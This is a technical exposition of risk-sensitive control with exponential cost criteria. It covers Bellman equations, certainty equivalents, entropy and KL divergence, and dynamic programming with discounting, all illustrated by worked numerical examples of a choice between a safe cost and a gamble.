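# Risk-sensitive control with exponential costs, the soft Bellman equation, and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

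## Background: costs, policies and dynamic programming

Risk-sensitive control is a branch of control theory that accounts for the spread of the total cost as well as its average. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which comes from machine learning, seeks a way of acting that keeps the average cost low and the choice of actions random. Both use the Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step under uncertainty, and dynamic programming, which solves such a model backwards from its last step. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, distinguishes planning, which uses a known mathematical model, from learning, which works without an explicit one. The equations in this section belong to planning, and learning algorithms approximate them from samples.

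### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process runs for T time steps, and T is its horizon. At time t the process is in some state x_t. The controller takes an action u_t and pays a step cost c_t(x_t, u_t). The next state is random: it is x′ with probability p(x′|x_t, u_t). After the last step the controller pays a terminal cost c_T(x_T), which depends on where the process has ended up. The total cost is

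C = c_0(x_0, u_0) + … + c_{T−1}(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1}) + c_T(x_T),

and it is a random number, because the states are random.

"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that still matters for the future. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. On a low battery it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but searching on a low battery sometimes leaves the robot stranded until somebody rescues it.

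A policy π gives the probability π(u|x) of taking each action u in each state x. A deterministic policy puts probability one on a single action in each state, and any other policy is random. The total cost can vary because the environment is random, because the policy is random, or both. Risk-sensitive control mainly concerns randomness in the environment, whereas maximum-entropy methods deliberately add randomness to the policy.

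### The Bellman equation

Write C_t for the cost from time t to the end. The value V^π_t(x) is the average of C_t when the process is in state x at time t and the controller follows π. The action value Q^π_t(x, u) is the average of C_t when the controller first takes action u, whatever π prescribes, and follows π afterwards. The costs add up, so

C_t = c_t(x_t, u_t) + C_{t+1}.

Now average both sides, given x_t = x and u_t = u. The step cost is then a fixed number and passes through the average unchanged. The law of total expectation deals with the rest: the average of C_{t+1} equals its average in each possible next state, weighted by the probability of that state. By the Markov property the average in state x′ does not depend on how the process got there, so it is simply V^π_{t+1}(x′). Hence

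Q^π_t(x, u) = c_t(x, u) + Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) V^π_{t+1}(x′),

and a further average, over the policy's choice of action, gives

V^π_t(x) = Σ_u π(u|x) Q^π_t(x, u).

These two lines form the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. The value at the horizon, V^π_T(x), is the terminal cost c_T(x), and we compute every earlier value from the equation by working backward from T.

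Finding the best policy takes one more step. Let V_{t+1}(x′), without the π, be the lowest average cost that any policy can achieve from x′. A lower value in any next state can only lower the weighted average over next states, so a controller that has just taken action u does best to act optimally from then on. That leaves the choice of u itself:

Q_t(x, u) = c_t(x, u) + Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) V_{t+1}(x′),

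V_t(x) = min_u Q_t(x, u).

This is the ordinary Bellman equation. An average of several numbers is never below the smallest of them, so a random policy can match the best single action but not beat it.

Bertsekas gives an example in which a machine must perform operations A, B, C and D, with A before B and C before D, and each change from one operation to the next has a set-up cost. The calculation works backward from the end. After A and then C, finishing with B and D costs 5 and finishing with D and B costs 9, so the value of that state, meaning its lowest remaining cost, is 5. One step earlier, with only A done, going to B costs 2 plus a remaining 9, and going to C costs 3 plus a remaining 5. The totals are 11 and 8, so the value is 8. Likewise, the state with only C done has value 7. Starting with A costs 5 and starting with C costs 3, so the full totals are 13 and 10, and the best order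 is C, A, B, D. The method works because the last part of an optimal plan is itself optimal for the problem that remains. In Bertsekas's illustration, if the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston runs through Chicago, then its last part is also the fastest route from Chicago to Boston.

When the problem involves chance, the derivation uses two properties of the average. A fixed cost can be moved outside it, and averaging in stages gives the same answer as averaging all at once. Not every summary of a random cost has both properties. The median, for instance, has the first but not the second, because a median of medians is generally not the overall median, so the recursion above does not hold for it.

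### One choice between a safe cost and a gamble

The scheduling problem was deterministic. The simplest problem with randomness has a single decision. In state x_0, the safe action always costs 4, while the gamble costs 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3.

To write this as a Markov decision process, let T = 1, set the step costs to zero and put the bill in the final state. The safe action leads to a state with terminal cost 4. The gamble leads to a state with terminal cost 0 or to one with terminal cost 10, so all the chance lies in the transition. The Bellman equation then gives

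Q(x_0, safe) = 4,

Q(x_0, gamble) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3,

and V(x_0) = 3. A controller that minimises average cost is risk-neutral, and a risk-neutral controller gambles. If it tossed a fair coin to choose between the two actions it would pay 3.5 on average, which is worse than gambling every time. Three times in ten the gamble costs 10, two and a half times the price of safety. Yet if the gamble were a sure cost of 3, both Q values would be exactly the same, and so would the decision.

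### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

People often do not choose by average payment alone. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a 5 per cent chance of receiving 1000 with a sure payment of 50. Both are worth 50 on average, but most people take the sure payment. Expected utility theory represents such preferences with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each amount of money. The decision-maker compares averages of u(X) instead of the payment X. If u is concave, each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. The decision-maker is then risk-averse, meaning that a possible gain does not make up for an equally likely loss of the same size.

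An average utility means little by itself, since utility has no natural unit. The certainty equivalent turns it back into money. It is the sure payment that the decision-maker finds exactly as good as the gamble:

CE(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]),

where E denotes the average. Take u(x) = √x. The lottery's average utility is 0.05 × √1000, about 1.58, and squaring that gives a certainty equivalent of 2.5. Someone with this utility function would trade the lottery for any sure payment above 2.5, although it is worth 50 on average. That is a severe degree of risk aversion, and it comes from a mild-looking curve.

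For costs, the inequality is reversed, so a risk-averse controller finds a random cost as bad as a sure cost *above* its average. In the example, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 3 for a risk-neutral controller and more than 3 for a risk-averse one, which switches to the safe action once the certainty equivalent exceeds 4. How far it rises above 3 depends on the utility function. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, the exponential utility is the most common choice in risk-sensitive dynamic decision-making. For a cost C, it gives the certainty equivalent (1/η) log E[exp(η C)], where η sets the attitude to risk.

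### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a distribution with probabilities p_i it is

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i,

with natural logarithms. Consider a policy that takes the safe action with probability 0.7 and the gamble with probability 0.3. Its entropy is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611. A fair coin between the two actions has entropy log 2 = 0.693, the most that two actions allow. A deterministic policy has entropy zero.

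This entropy measures the randomness of the actions, not of the cost. The outcomes of the gamble also have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and so an entropy of 0.611, but that uncertainty comes from the environment. A policy that always gambles has an action entropy of zero, however uncertain its cost is. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning minimises expected cost minus α times the action entropy, where the weight α is called the temperature.

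The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution q departs from another distribution p:

D(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i / p_i).

The KL divergence D(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p), weighted by q. Let p be the gamble's true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, and let q be a fair coin. Then D(q‖p) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) = −0.168 + 0.255 = 0.087. Swapping p and q gives D(p‖q) = 0.082, so the KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense.

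It is never negative, though. For any positive z, log z ≤ z − 1, and so

−D(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i log(p_i / q_i) ≤ Σ_i (p_i − q_i) = 0,

with equality only when q and p are the same. This small fact is very useful in optimisation. If an objective has the form "constant plus D(q‖p)" and q is free, the best q is p and the minimum is the constant. There is also a direct link to entropy. For a choice among n actions, the divergence of a policy from the uniform distribution is log n minus the policy's entropy. With two actions and the probabilities above, that is 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082, the figure just found for D(p‖q). A bonus for entropy is therefore the same thing as a penalty for departing from uniform choice.

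### Signs, letters and units

Control theorists usually minimise costs, while reinforcement learning researchers usually maximise rewards. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the value of a policy as its expected sum of rewards. The notation above, in which costs are minimised, comes from *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024), which connects the two fields. A positive η means risk aversion, a negative η means risk-seeking, and the limit as η goes to zero is risk-neutral. The temperature α is positive, and the policy becomes deterministic as α goes to zero.

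Converting a paper from rewards to costs is mostly a matter of negating the rewards, V and Q, and replacing maxima with minima. For example, the can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* receives a reward of +1 for a can and −3 for a rescue, so the corresponding costs are −1 and 3.

The sign of the risk parameter depends on how the objective is written. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz maximise −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γR)] for a total reward R, with γ positive for risk aversion. Substituting R = −C and changing the overall sign turns this into minimising (1/γ) log E[exp(γC)], so their γ is η. If the objective is instead to maximise (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], then β = −η and a positive β is risk-seeking.

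Some letters also mean different things in different works. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), γ is a discount factor, a number that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive.

| Work | Objective | State, action | Letters that can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and Kashima | minimise cost | x, u | α is the order of a Rényi divergence; the temperature is fixed at 1 |
| Bertsekas | minimise cost | x, u | J is the value function; α is the discount factor |
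| Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | maximise reward | x, a | γ is the risk parameter; β is the discount factor |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | maximise reward | s, a | γ is the discount factor |

Both η and α have units. The product ηC must be dimensionless to be exponentiated, so η has units of 1/cost, while α has units of cost. If costs are measured in cents instead of dollars, they become a hundred times larger, so η must be a hundred times smaller and α a hundred times larger to keep the controller's behavior the same. The same kind of rescaling, with every cost divided by α and η multiplied by α, extends Ito and Kashima's results to any temperature.

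### Two similar equations

The exponential criterion and the entropy bonus change different parts of the ordinary Bellman equation. The exponential criterion replaces the average over next states with the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning keeps the average over next states but replaces the minimum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The two operations look almost identical when written down, which raises the question of whether risk-sensitive control and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning are the same method. Ito and Kashima point out that treating control as probabilistic inference leads to a recursion with exponentials over both actions and next states, which resembles the Bellman equation of risk-seeking control but does not coincide with it.

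## The exponential cost criterion and its risk-neutral limit

A controller with the exponential criterion chooses its policy to minimise

ρ_η(C) = (1/η) log E[exp(η C)],

the certainty equivalent of the total cost C under exponential utility. Howard and Matheson brought it to Markov decision processes in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit that paper with coining the name, and many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean this criterion in particular.

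In the running example, the gamble costs 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. At η = 0.1, exp(ηC) is 1 or 2.718, with an average of 1.515. The logarithm of that is 0.4157, and dividing by 0.1 gives a risk-adjusted cost of 4.157. The safe action costs 4 whatever η is, so the controller chooses it. At η = −0.1, the same steps give 2.10 for the gamble, so a controller would choose the safe action only if it cost less than 2.10. The preferred action changes at η ≈ 0.087, where the gamble's risk-adjusted cost is 4.

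### Mean, variance and the higher terms

Two standard series show how the criterion depends on the distribution of costs. Expanding the exponential gives

E[exp(ηC)] = 1 + η E[C] + (η²/2) E[C²] + …,

and log(1 + z) = z − z²/2 + … then gives

log E[exp(ηC)] = η E[C] + (η²/2)(E[C²] − E[C]²) + ….

The last bracket is the variance. Dividing by η, and carrying the series two terms further,

ρ_η(C) = E[C] + (η/2) Var(C) + (η²/6) κ₃ + (η³/24) κ₄ + ….

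The cumulants of C are its mean, its variance, κ₃, κ₄ and so on. The third cumulant, κ₃, is the average of (C − E[C])³, which is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high costs.

The gamble has variance 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 21, so at η = 0.1 the first two terms give 3 + 1.05 = 4.05, compared with the exact 4.157. The third cumulant, κ₃ = 84, adds 0.14, which brings the total to 4.19, slightly too high. At η = −0.1 the first two terms give 1.95, again below the exact value of 2.10. The κ₃ term is proportional to η², so a long upper tail raises the value for both risk-averse and risk-seeking controllers.

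For a normally distributed cost, every cumulant after the second is zero, so the formula "mean plus η/2 times variance" is exact, as Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*. For other distributions it can be badly wrong. At η = 1 it gives the gamble a value of 13.5, although the gamble never costs more than 10. A controller that minimised mean plus half the variance would therefore accept a certain cost of 13 to avoid the gamble. The exponential criterion avoids this error because its value always lies between the lowest and highest possible costs.

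### From the best case to the worst

For a fixed random cost C, ρ_η(C) is nondecreasing in η. For 0 < η < η′, the function z^(η′/η) is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives E[exp(ηC)]^(η′/η) ≤ E[exp(η′C)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by η′ gives ρ_η(C) ≤ ρ_η′(C). A similar argument covers negative η. *The Relative Entropy of Expectation and Price* (2025) gives the same result for returns, with the inequality reversed.

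| η | Value of the gamble | Mean plus η/2 × variance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.36 | −7.5 | gamble |
| −0.1 | 2.10 | 1.95 | gamble |
| 0.01 | 3.106 | 3.105 | gamble |
| 0.1 | 4.157 | 4.05 | safe |
| 1 | 8.80 | 13.5 | safe |
| 10 | 9.88 | 108 | safe |

At the two ends, the value approaches the best and the worst outcome. Let c be the highest possible cost and p its probability. For positive η, the average of exp(ηC) is at least p exp(ηc) and at most exp(ηc), and therefore

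c + (log p)/η ≤ ρ_η(C) ≤ c.

As η grows, (log p)/η vanishes and only c is left. The same argument with the lowest cost gives the limit at minus infinity.

The probability p drops out in the limit, but a rare disaster has little effect on the criterion unless η is large. For a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 10, and no cost otherwise, the criterion equals 0.022 at η = 1, 5.39 at η = 3, and 8.62 at η = 10. An outcome of probability zero has no effect at any η. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), which proves both limits for payoffs, gives an example in which a play could loop forever and earn 0. This happens with probability zero, so the worst case is the payoff of 1 that the player otherwise gets.

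In the running example, the best action changes once as η rises. In a larger problem it can change several times, at values of η called breakpoints, but Marthe and colleagues prove that a finite Markov decision process with a finite horizon has only finitely many of them. For each policy, E[exp(ηC)] is a finite sum of exponentials in η, and two such sums either agree everywhere or cross finitely often over the relevant range of η. Between breakpoints, a small error in η does not change the optimal policy.

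### Exponential utility at zero

Setting η = 0 in exp(ηC) turns every cost into 1. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, minimise the average of sgn(γ) exp(γC), where sgn(γ) is the sign of their risk parameter γ. This objective tends to +1 for every policy as γ falls to zero, and to −1 as γ rises to zero. They accordingly exclude γ = 0 and warn that it is not the risk-neutral problem. (They also call positive γ risk-seeking, although with costs to be minimised it makes the controller risk-averse.)

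The flattening also affects computation. For any fixed error tolerance, their algorithm needs no iterations once γ is close enough to zero, because its starting guess is already within the tolerance. But when η is small, an error of ε in the average of exp(ηC) produces an error of about ε/η in the certainty equivalent, so the tolerance has to shrink with η for the answer to be accurate in units of cost.

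Taking the logarithm and dividing by η undoes the flattening. At η = 0.001, the averages of exp(ηC) are nearly equal, at 1.003015 for the gamble and 1.004008 for the safe action, but the certainty equivalents are 3.01 and 4. As η goes to zero, log E[exp(ηC)] also goes to zero, and the ratio log E[exp(ηC)]/η tends to the derivative of its numerator at η = 0, which is E[C]. Marthe and colleagues define the criterion to be the mean at η = 0, where the formula would divide by zero.

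Another fix is to rescale the utility before taking the limit. The expected value of (exp(ηC) − 1)/η gives the same ranking of gambles as the certainty equivalent, and the function tends to C as η → 0. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use the corresponding form for rewards, (1 − exp(−γt))/γ.

### Adding a sure cost

Suppose every outcome becomes dearer by the same amount k. Since exp(η(C + k)) = exp(ηk) exp(ηC), the constant factor passes through the average and the logarithm turns it back into a sum:

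ρ_η(C + k) = ρ_η(C) + k.

With a fee of 100 added to both actions, the safe one costs 104 and the gamble is equivalent to a certain cost of 104.157, so the choice stays the same. Howard and Matheson assumed this property and named it the "delta property". Economists call it constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. It means that costs already incurred do not affect how a controller treats the risks ahead, and dynamic programming with exponential costs depends on this.

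Most utility functions lack this property. With the square-root utility from the earlier lottery example, a 5 per cent chance of 1000 is worth 2.5 to someone with nothing and 41.85 to someone who already has 1000.

Only exponential and linear utility have it, and the reason goes back to Pratt, in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, published in 1964. Let a controller judge costs by the average of some increasing function ℓ. It faces a sure cost m plus a small random cost Z, with mean zero and variance σ². Its certainty equivalent is m + π, where the risk premium π solves

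ℓ(m + π) = E[ℓ(m + Z)].

To leading order the left side is ℓ(m) + π ℓ′(m) and the right side is ℓ(m) + (σ²/2) ℓ″(m), so

π ≈ (σ²/2) × ℓ″(m)/ℓ′(m).

Under CARA the premium is the same at every m, so ℓ″/ℓ′ must be a constant, η. Then log ℓ′ is a straight line with slope η, so ℓ′ is proportional to exp(ηm). Integrating ℓ′ gives an exponential, or a straight line if η = 0. *Additive consistency of risk measures* (2013) extends the result to criteria that distort probabilities as well as amounts of money. For these criteria too, adding a sure amount shifts the value by that amount only if the utility function is exponential or the identity.

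### Doubling the stakes

Multiplying all costs by a positive number λ does not multiply the value by λ. Instead,

ρ_η(λC) = λ ρ_{λη}(C),

so larger stakes act like a larger η. At η = 0.05 the gamble is worth 3.56 and the controller takes it. Now double everything, so that the safe action costs 8 and the gamble costs 0 or 20. The gamble is worth 8.31, and the same controller refuses it. This differs from a change of currency, because the stakes themselves have grown.

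Shrinking the stakes has the same effect as shrinking η, so a controller with any fixed η is nearly risk-neutral about small enough gambles.

A certainty equivalent with some aversion to risk cannot both scale with the stakes and shift with sure amounts. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) cites a result that certainty equivalents scale with the stakes only for logarithmic and power utilities, and shift with sure amounts essentially only for linear and exponential ones. Only linear utility has both properties, and its certainty equivalent is the plain average.

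The value of η can therefore be interpreted only relative to the scale of the costs. Its reciprocal, 1/η, is easier to interpret because it is an amount of money, which decision analysts call the risk tolerance. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, describes Ronald Howard's quick way to estimate it as roughly the amount r at which someone is indifferent to an even chance of winning r or losing r/2. At η = 0.1 the tolerance is 10, so the controller in the example would be about indifferent between doing nothing and a coin toss that saves it 10 or costs it 5. In interviews with top executives, Howard typically found a tolerance of about one-sixth of the book value of the company's equity. Smith argues that large companies with well-diversified shareholders should have a much larger tolerance, and therefore a much smaller η.

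Marthe and colleagues, who find the parameter hard to set directly, connect it to a more familiar question: how likely is the cost to reach some threshold t? For any positive η, Chernoff's inequality gives

P(C ≥ t) ≤ exp(−η (t − ρ_η(C))).

For the gamble and t = 10, the true probability is 0.3, and the bound is 0.56 at η = 0.1 and 0.30 at η = 1. If the bound is minimized over the policy and η together, the user only has to name a threshold.

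For positive η, the exponential criterion is convex, meaning that the value of a mixture of two costs is at most the same mixture of their values. Diversifying across equally valued gambles therefore never raises the value. At η = 0.1, two independent gambles at half the stakes have a combined value of 3.56, against 4.157 for the single full-sized one, although the average cost is 3 in both cases. The controller would accept the pair and refuse the single gamble. A coherent risk measure must also double when all costs double. The exponential criterion does not, and *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that it is therefore not coherent. Conditional value at risk, the average cost in a chosen worst fraction of cases, is coherent.

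### Heavy upper tails

So far the costs have been bounded. With unbounded costs, exp(ηC) can grow faster than the probabilities shrink, and its average is then infinite.

Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, give an example from insurance. An insurer that covers a random claim C for a premium P has a net cost of C − P. By the shift property, the entropic risk of this cost is ρ_η(C) − P, so the lowest premium the insurer can accept is ρ_η(C). In their example, the claim follows a Gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 0.24, and so has mean 2.4. The lowest premium is then −(10/η) log(1 − 0.24η), which is 2.74 at η = 1, 3.27 at η = 2 and 8.05 at η = 4. For η ≥ 1/0.24 ≈ 4.17 it is infinite, so the insurer will not cover the claim at any premium.

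The tail of a Gamma distribution shrinks exponentially, so the criterion is finite for small enough η. If the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the criterion is infinite for every positive η. For example, suppose that the chance of a cost above c is 1/c³ for every c ≥ 1. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75, but exp(ηc) eventually outgrows c³ however small η is. The criterion therefore does not approach the mean as η decreases to 0, since it is infinite even at η = 0.000001 and equals 1.5 only at η = 0. A controller also cannot use it to rank two actions with such tails, even if one clearly has lower costs, because both have infinite value. Sampled data do not reveal the problem, because an average over a finite sample is always finite.

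A Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a fixed horizon has only finitely many possible total costs, so the exponential criterion is always finite. With a random horizon, it can be infinite. Suppose each step costs 1 and the process stops after each step with probability 0.1. The average total cost is 10. The probability of lasting more than n steps is 0.9ⁿ, so the criterion is finite only if 0.9 exp(η) is less than 1, which means η must be below about 0.105. The criterion is 30.3 at η = 0.1 and infinite at η = 0.11.

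## Dynamic programming with exponential costs

With a fixed horizon, a controller can minimise the exponential criterion by working backward from the last step, much as in the risk-neutral case.

### From a sum to a product

Write C_t again for the cost from time t to the end, so that C_t = c_t(x_t, u_t) + C_{t+1}. The exponential turns this sum into a product:

exp(ηC_t) = exp(ηc_t(x_t, u_t)) × exp(ηC_{t+1}).

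Given x_t = x and u_t = u, the first factor is a fixed number and passes through the average. For the second factor, let W^π_{t+1}(x′) be the average of exp(ηC_{t+1}) when the process is in state x′ at time t+1 and the controller follows π. By the Markov property,

E[exp(ηC_t) | x, u] = exp(ηc_t(x, u)) Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) W^π_{t+1}(x′).

Take η positive, so that a lower average of exp(ηC) means a lower certainty equivalent, and let W_t(x), without the π, be the lowest average that any policy can achieve. Every factor on the right is positive so, as before, the controller does best to act optimally from the next step on:

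W_t(x) = min_u exp(ηc_t(x, u)) Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) W_{t+1}(x′),

starting from W_T(x) = exp(ηc_T(x)). This is the multiplicative form of the risk-sensitive Bellman equation. For negative η the minimum becomes a maximum, because (1/η) log W then falls as W rises.

To get back to units of cost, set V_t(x) = (1/η) log W_t(x). The product becomes a sum again:

Q_t(x, u) = c_t(x, u) + (1/η) log Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) exp(ηV_{t+1}(x′)),

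V_t(x) = min_u Q_t(x, u).

In this form, the risk-sensitive Bellman equation has a minimum for either sign of η.

For example, put one step in front of the choice between the safe cost of 4 and the gamble. The controller first pays 1. Then, with probability one half, it has to make the choice, and otherwise it owes nothing more. At η = 0.1 the choice has value 4, because the controller plays safe, so the value at the start is

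1 + 10 log(0.5 exp(0.4) + 0.5) = 3.20.

The total cost is 5 or 1 with equal probability, and working from it directly gives the same answer, 10 log(0.5 exp(0.5) + 0.5 exp(0.1)) = 3.20. A risk-neutral controller would gamble and has value 2.5.

The recursion takes no more computation than the ordinary one. In their 2025 planning paper, Marthe and colleagues give its computational complexity as the number of time steps times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. In the multiplicative form, exp(ηC) overflows standard double precision once ηC exceeds about 709. The logarithmic form avoids this if the program subtracts the largest exponent before averaging.

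If the step cost is random but independent of the next state, its certainty equivalent replaces c_t(x, u). If the step cost depends on the next state, it must go inside the same average as V.

### An ordinary minimum over actions

The exponentials in this equation run over next states, while the minimum over actions is an ordinary one. The controller can therefore always take a single action with the lowest Q, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

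Choosing randomly between two actions cannot beat choosing the better one. The average of exp(ηC) under the random choice lies between the averages for the two actions, so its certainty equivalent lies between theirs. At η = 0.1, a fair coin toss between the safe action and the gamble has a certainty equivalent of 4.08, compared with 4 for the safe action. The same argument works for negative η, so risk-seeking controllers have no reason to randomise either. A random choice is equally good only when the two actions tie, as these do at η ≈ 0.087.

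A Boltzmann policy picks each action u with probability proportional to exp(−Q(x, u)/α). If the gamble has a Q value of 4.157 and the alternative has a Q value of 4, the policy gambles about 46 per cent of the time at temperature α = 1, whereas the risk-sensitive controller never does. In *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026) therefore search only for deterministic policies that depend on the current state and time step.

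### Costs already paid

Under exponential utility, the shift property implies that a cost y already incurred does not affect the controller's choice, though it can under most other utility functions.

Take a controller that minimises the average *squared* total cost, and give it the choice between the safe action and the gamble after it has paid y. The safe action scores

(y + 4)² = y² + 8y + 16,

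and the gamble scores

0.7y² + 0.3(y + 10)² = y² + 6y + 30.

The safe action is better if y is below 7, and the gamble if y is above 7. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot choose the better action in both cases.

Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, solve the problem for general utility functions by making y part of the state. Let ℓ be the increasing function by which the controller judges total cost, and let V_n(x, y) be the lowest average of ℓ(y + remaining cost) with n steps to go. With no terminal cost,

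V_0(x, y) = ℓ(y),

V_n(x, y) = min_u Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) V_{n−1}(x′, y + c(x, u)).

This is an ordinary Bellman equation on pairs (x, y), with the whole penalty applied at the end, but its table can become large. If the controller repeatedly chooses between the safe action and the gamble, y can take three values after one round, six after two and ten after three. With less regular costs, the number of values can grow exponentially.

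If ℓ(y) = exp(ηy) with η positive, then V_n(x, y) = exp(ηy) V_n(x, 0) at every step, so the recursion can be solved over x alone. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) likewise lists exponential utility among the few special cases that need no extra state.

This is closely related to time consistency. A plan is time-consistent if a controller that re-solves the problem from a state it reaches later still finds the rest of the plan optimal. Undiscounted exponential costs give time-consistent plans. Squared costs do so only if the controller keeps track of y. After incurring a cost of 8, it should gamble, but if it ignores that cost when it re-solves the problem, it chooses the safe option.

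Some methods avoid the problem by applying a risk measure at each step to the value of the next state, instead of to the total cost. This generally changes the objective. Suppose the cost is 1 if two fair coins both land heads and 0 otherwise, and the risk measure is the average cost in the worst half of cases. Applied to the total cost, it gives 0.5. Applied step by step, it gives 1 after a first head, because the worst half of cases is a second head, and 0 after a first tail. At the start, the worst half of cases is a first head, so the overall value is 1, the same as for a certain loss, although the loss has probability 1/4. The exponential criterion gives (1/η) log((3 + exp(η))/4) whether it is applied to the total cost or step by step.

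### Which criteria need no extra state

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that, under several conditions, the exponential criteria are essentially the only ones that allow exact dynamic programming on the original states. These criteria include the mean as the case η = 0.

It concerns processes with a finite horizon and no discounting. A backward procedure computes the full distribution of the future total for each action and, in each state, keeps the action whose distribution scores best under the criterion. A criterion qualifies if this procedure finds an optimal policy in *every* such process, from every state and time step. The criterion must also be continuous, meaning that a small change in the distribution, measured by the average gap between quantiles (the Wasserstein distance), changes the score only slightly. Two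 criteria that rank all distributions in the same order count as one.

The proof uses the fact that the Bellman recursion mixes distributions when it moves to a random next state and shifts them when it adds the step cost. If one distribution is better than another, it must remain better after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. By the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous criterion with this property ranks distributions by the average of some utility function. Shifting the distributions by the step cost must also preserve their order. By Pratt's argument, only linear and exponential utility functions meet this requirement.

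The conditions matter. The worst possible cost is not a continuous criterion, since an outcome of tiny probability can change it completely, but it does have a recursion on the original states:

V_t(x) = min_u [c_t(x, u) + max_{x′} V_{t+1}(x′)],

where the maximum runs over the next states that are possible after u. This is the limit of the risk-sensitive Bellman equation as η goes to infinity. Quantiles are not continuous either, but they fail under mixing.

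Some processes can also be easier to solve than the general case. In a casino game that Bäuerle and Rieder solve, power utility needs no extra variable because the state is the gambler's capital, which already reflects past wins and losses.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restates the theorem with the conditions that the horizon is finite and costs are undiscounted. Santos and colleagues shorten it to the claim that the exponential criterion is the only risk measure with a dynamic programming decomposition, although their paper also covers discounted costs. With discounting, the theorem does not apply as stated, and even the exponential criterion needs a modified recursion.

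### Discounting the total cost

Many control problems have no fixed end. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, keeps the total finite by giving the cost at step k the weight δ^k:

C = c_0 + δc_1 + δ²c_2 + ….

Let C′ be the discounted cost from the next step on, as seen from that step, so that C = c_0 + δC′. The rule for changing the stakes gives ρ_η(δC′) = δρ_{δη}(C′). The optimal value therefore depends on the risk parameter as well as on the state:

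V(x, η) = min_u [c(x, u) + (1/η) log Σ_{x′} p(x′|x, u) exp(ηδV(x′, δη))].

The value at η depends on the value at δη, which depends on the value at δ²η, and so on. At step k the controller uses the risk parameter ηδ^k.

Suppose the controller chooses between the safe action and the gamble at every step, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. The gambles are independent, so it can make each choice separately.

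| Step | Effective risk parameter | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 4.157 | safe |
| 1 | 0.09 | 4.035 | safe |
| 2 | 0.081 | 3.926 | gamble |
| 3 | 0.0729 | 3.828 | gamble |
| 10 | 0.0349 | 3.382 | gamble |

The optimal policy changes over time even though the available choice stays the same. Jaquette proved in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) that optimal policies exist for this criterion but need not be stationary, meaning they may use different rules at different times.

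The plan is also no longer time-consistent. If the controller solves the problem again at step 2, still with η = 0.1, it is back at step 0 of a new problem and chooses the safe action. A controller that does this at every step never gambles. It incurs a discounted total cost of 40, although its initial plan has a certainty equivalent of 35.8. To carry out that plan, it has to keep track of the time. *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) shows the same pattern for processes with random times between jumps, where the best action under exponential utility depends on the time but not on the cost so far.

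Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) show in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy becomes stationary after a finite number of steps. For any discount factor, a single stationary policy is optimal for all risk parameters in some interval next to zero. Since ηδ^k shrinks towards zero, it eventually enters that interval and stays there. In the example this happens at step 2, but with η = 1 it would happen at step 24.

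Jaquette had already stated this result, but Bäuerle and colleagues found the original proof very hard to follow. They could not reconstruct two of its key inequalities and found another to be false as stated, so they gave a new proof. The result does not extend to infinite state spaces, where there may be no optimal policy that eventually becomes stationary.

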